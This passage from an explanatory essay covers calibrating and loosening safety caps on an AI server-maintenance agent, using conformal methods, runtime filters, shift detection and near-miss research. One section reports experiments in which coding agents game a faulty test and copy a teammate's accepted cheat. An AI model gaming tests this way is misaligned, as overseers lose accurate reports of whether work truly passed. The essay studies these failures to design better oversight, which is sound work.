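Interventions also help to determine the shape of the tail. The central estimate predicts 71 stops over 100,000 tasks, or about five weeks, and the pessimistic estimate predicts 113. Chance would usually move either count by only about ten, so the engineers could probably tell which curve is closer. The original log was too small to show this. A count near 71 would support raising the cap to 22%, provided that the agent hasn't changed its behavior to avoid the cap.

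They would also need to confirm the assumed overshoots. Even 300 stops, which would take five months to collect in live service, should include only about two overshoots of more than 10 points. A 22% cap would then prevent about 350 stops a year, saving $17,000 if each stop costs $50 of an engineer's time. The company might reasonably decide this isn't worth the trouble.

### Loosening in stages

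A pilot in Utah shows how people can loosen oversight step by step. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that an AI from Nolla Health may now issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

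By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the error rate is below 3%, and 500 would show that it is below 0.6%. These stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. The short list of treatments makes that more acceptable because it limits the harm a missed error could do.

The first stage can also produce near misses without exposing patients to the errors. If physicians corrected ten of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI's own error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, even though no patient had received a wrong prescription. Any decision to move to the next stage should take these corrections into account, because the number of patients only reflects how long the stage has run.

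The server company could copy this design. At first, an engineer would approve each task that needed to go from 20% to 22%. Later, the engineer would review such tasks after they ran, and eventually check only a sample. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate a similar step, using data from an old policy known to be safe to determine how far a new, untested one may depart from it at a chosen level of risk.

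### Letting software adjust the limit

Fixed conformal calibration can fail when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the threshold after every result. Their method predicts a range that should contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, and updates its working error rate as follows:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

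Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the current range, and γ is the step size. The error eₜ is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.0955, which makes the next range wider. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

No matter how the data change, the average miss rate over *T* steps will differ from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). In this example, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well for all of them. A fixed version failed clearly for several, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

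Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where λ sets how boldly the system acts, ε is the acceptable average loss, ℓₜ is the latest loss and η is the step size. For the server agent, λ could be the cap itself. Outages are too rare to serve as the loss, so the engineers could count a loss of 1 whenever a task overshoots past 25%. Suppose they accept 50 such peaks per million tasks, or about one a week, and use a step of one percentage point.

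| Event | Cap afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% |
| 10,000 tasks with no peak above 25% | 20.5% |
| One peak above 25% | 19.5% |
| 20,000 tasks with no peak above 25% | 20.5% |
| Two peaks above 25% | 18.5% |

On the central estimate, the cap would settle near 19%, where about 50 tasks per million pass 25%.

The method guarantees that the average loss after *t* steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K)/t

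where λₛ is a setting strict enough to keep the average loss within the target whatever happens, and *K* is the number of steps it may need to take effect. If a cap of zero would prevent all such peaks from the next task onwards, the bound after a million tasks is 50 + 21, or 71 peaks. If hardware faults alone could take 25% of the servers offline, no such setting would exist and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

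In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to adjust the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot would fail to grasp no more than 5% of items. The robot met that target while handling items quickly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used the same kind of update to decide how heavily to weigh overseers' concerns against a language-model agent's preferences, and violation rates came close to the chosen targets.

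### What an average guarantee allows

The bound of 71 peaks would still hold if all 71 happened on one afternoon. Another experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues shows why this can matter. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area, among pedestrians whose movements were recorded from real people, while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size, it averaged 3.3 metres and still collided with someone. It avoided collisions with three larger step sizes, but all these results come from a single video.

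Later methods reduce the problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on errors over shorter periods, under some assumptions about the data. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) is designed to keep a language model's error rate within its limit at every point in a run. In tests where the questions changed over time, it failed in none of the ten runs, while some other calibration methods failed in all ten.

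A more basic weakness is that the software has to detect the harm, or at least the near miss. If the logging stopped recording peaks above 25%, the server cap would rise by one point a week and reach 30% in ten weeks. The engineers should therefore set a fixed ceiling based on the target accident rate. A ceiling doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only make the cap stricter.

Using outages as the loss would not help. Even if each outage lowered the cap by ten points, the guarantee after a year would still allow about three outages, 30 times the target. Automatic adjustment therefore suits near misses that are frequent and quickly visible, and the company still needs a tail estimate to relate near misses to outages.

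### Filters for changing environments

Several runtime filters published in 2026 tighten a limit before harm occurs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents one for robots that use a learned model to predict what will happen next. At each step, the filter compares the last prediction with the robot's sensor readings. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a margin of uncertainty, then evaluates the worst state within that margin. If that state looks too dangerous, a backup policy takes control.

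In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from an obstacle, while the filters they compared it with failed to prevent a crash. They also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the model received delayed camera images, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as their filter. Their filter has no formal safety guarantee, and in another simulation it left more tasks unfinished when the model was less accurate.

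The server engineers could use the same signal without waiting for near misses. Their software could predict each task's peak and tighten the cap when its predictions became less accurate.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) sets the limit for each action by dividing the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left. If a car has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, each action may use up to 0.1. If it has used 8 after 50 steps, each remaining action may use only 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers the limit further. In four simulated driving tasks, this method reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

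The same formula loosens the limit after a quiet period. A car that has used none of its budget after 90 steps may use 1 unit on each of the last ten, ten times the original allowance. In the results, cars with the filter crashed less than cars without it but usually came closer to danger. A near-miss measure such as minimum distance may therefore relate differently to accidents after a limit changes.

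In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researcher has the filter tighten its threshold when the forecast change in the environment is larger than changes from which the agent has recovered safely before. In the 1,000 steps after a change, the full method reduced violations from 6.9% to 4.4%. But conditions changed every two steps on average, so each of those periods contained about 500 further changes. The result shows fewer violations in an unstable environment, but not how well the agent recovers from a single change. The paper also does not fully analyze how much useful work the agent still did.

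### When to discard the old distribution

A new version of the agent's model can make the old near-miss distribution useless, even if average performance looks the same. The engineers can keep the 40% harm boundary, which depends on the servers. They can also keep the overshoot measurements if overshoots depend only on the maintenance software. But they need a new log of peaks, and they should use a tighter cap until they have one.

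Smaller changes, such as a new style of prompt, can also make a limit too loose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds that decide when a model should answer a question, set to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When new prompts asked the model to reason, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. Recalibrating it, which takes a few hundred labelled examples, lowered the rate to 6.7%. A change to formal wording had almost no effect. Since not every change requires a new threshold, developers can check whether the old one still works before replacing it.

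New tools may create dangers that the log does not measure, such as deleted databases, and each danger needs its own measure and log.

If new users change only the mix of jobs, the engineers can keep part of the old evidence. In the earlier example, emergency repairs accounted for half of the large peaks and almost all of the estimated 5.5 outages per million tasks without a cap. If the number of repairs doubled, the engineers could keep the fitted curve for repairs and double its weight, which would raise the estimate to about 11 outages per million tasks.

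An adversary is harder to deal with because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next. Engineers should plan for the worst instruction the agent might follow and make sure the software would reject it.

Some changes are unannounced, so the engineers also need a way to detect them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed set of earlier scores, measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test detected 86.8% of changes, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 inputs on average. These changes were fairly easy to detect because most of the new inputs were harmful prompts and the earlier ones were benign. With mixed traffic like that in real use, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless Leong recalibrated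 the alarm.

Such a test could still miss a dangerous change in the server agent. If the share of tasks above 10% doubled from 2% to 4%, the largest gap between the old and new distributions might be only two percentage points, and with 2,000 new tasks the usual test detects only gaps of about three points or more. Counting the tasks above 10% would reveal the change, since there would be about 80 instead of 40. The engineers should monitor the tail separately. They should also keep the original log as the reference, because a reference updated with recent data can hide a slow drift.

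### How organizations misread near misses

Even good near-miss data can lead people to loosen a limit for the wrong reason. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing seven astronauts, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that erosion on one earlier flight had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three because a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

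The night before the launch, managers also looked at whether cold weather made the damage more likely. They compared only flights with damaged O-rings, and among those the temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission's report added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. Comparing the near misses with the uneventful flights would have shown the managers this pattern.

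Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that people judge near misses to be successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, two groups received the same information about possible failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe a study of this kind in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Participants controlling a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive despite a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of destroying the wheels. About 75% of those told that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

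The near misses seem to have changed how people felt about the risk without changing their estimate of it, since both groups said they knew the risk was 40%. Past success could have been a sensible reason to doubt that figure, because a rover facing a 40% risk per storm would have only a 22% chance of surviving three storms. The participants lost nothing real if the rover failed, so the effect of near misses may be smaller when the stakes are high.

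Experience does not necessarily prevent this mistake. Newswise, a research news service, reports on studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the same researchers' finding that people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

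### Agents that copy an accepted violation

AI agents can also treat an unpunished violation as permission. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which they could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed agents to report the faulty test instead.

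Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work. Other experiments used the same cheat and changed only its label. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer had assessed the cheat, almost always rejecting it, 34% of the agents who saw the cheat still cheated.

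Cheating also spread without an acceptance label. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company should therefore test its own agents before assuming that cheating will spread among them.

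If the server agents can read records of earlier tasks, an entry that marks a 26% peak as "completed" could have a similar effect. One near miss might then lead to many, and the engineers could no longer treat them as independent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the other agents before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. The company could also remove such entries from the shared record, although Vaid did not test this.

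### Rules fixed in advance

The company can make these errors less likely by deciding, before it sees any evidence, what evidence would lead it to change the cap. The rules for the server agent might be as follows.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 or more than 22 stops in 20,000 tasks | Investigate before changing the cap |
| Any task that passes 35% | Lower the cap to 15% the same day, then look for the cause |
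| A new model version or new tools | Use a 15% cap until a new log of 20,000 replica tasks is ready |
| Six months of stops and overshoots that match the central estimate | Consider raising the cap by one point |

On the central estimate, a task should exceed 35% only about once in two and a half years. If a task exceeded that level in the first month, the estimate would probably be wrong, and a 15% cap would limit the danger while the engineers investigated.

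The rules should also fix the dates on which the company may consider loosening the cap. Even if nothing changes, there is almost an even chance that at least one week in a year will have six or fewer stops, so managers who can choose when to look will eventually find a week that seems to justify a looser cap. Engineers should be able to tighten the cap whenever they see an unexpected danger, but loosening it should need approval from whoever set the target accident rate.

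A single report can justify a narrow correction, but a general rule needs more evidence. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that learns from mistakes that users report. The guardrail uses narrow corrections in similar cases, but applies a broad rule only when a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability passes a set threshold.

The wording of a near-miss report matters too. Near-miss researchers on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb distinguish "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as a warning. A report could describe the same 28% peak as "completed without an outage" or as "12 points from an outage". The second wording is more useful because it gives the remaining margin.

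Reviewers should then determine what prevented the harm. Suppose a task overshoots the cap and reaches 34%. If it went no further because the software refused more shutdowns, the cap worked, though with less margin than the engineers had planned. If it stopped only because the agent had no more servers on its list, the cap did nothing, and a longer list could have caused an outage. The logged peak would be 34% in both cases, but only the second is a reason to doubt that the cap works at all.
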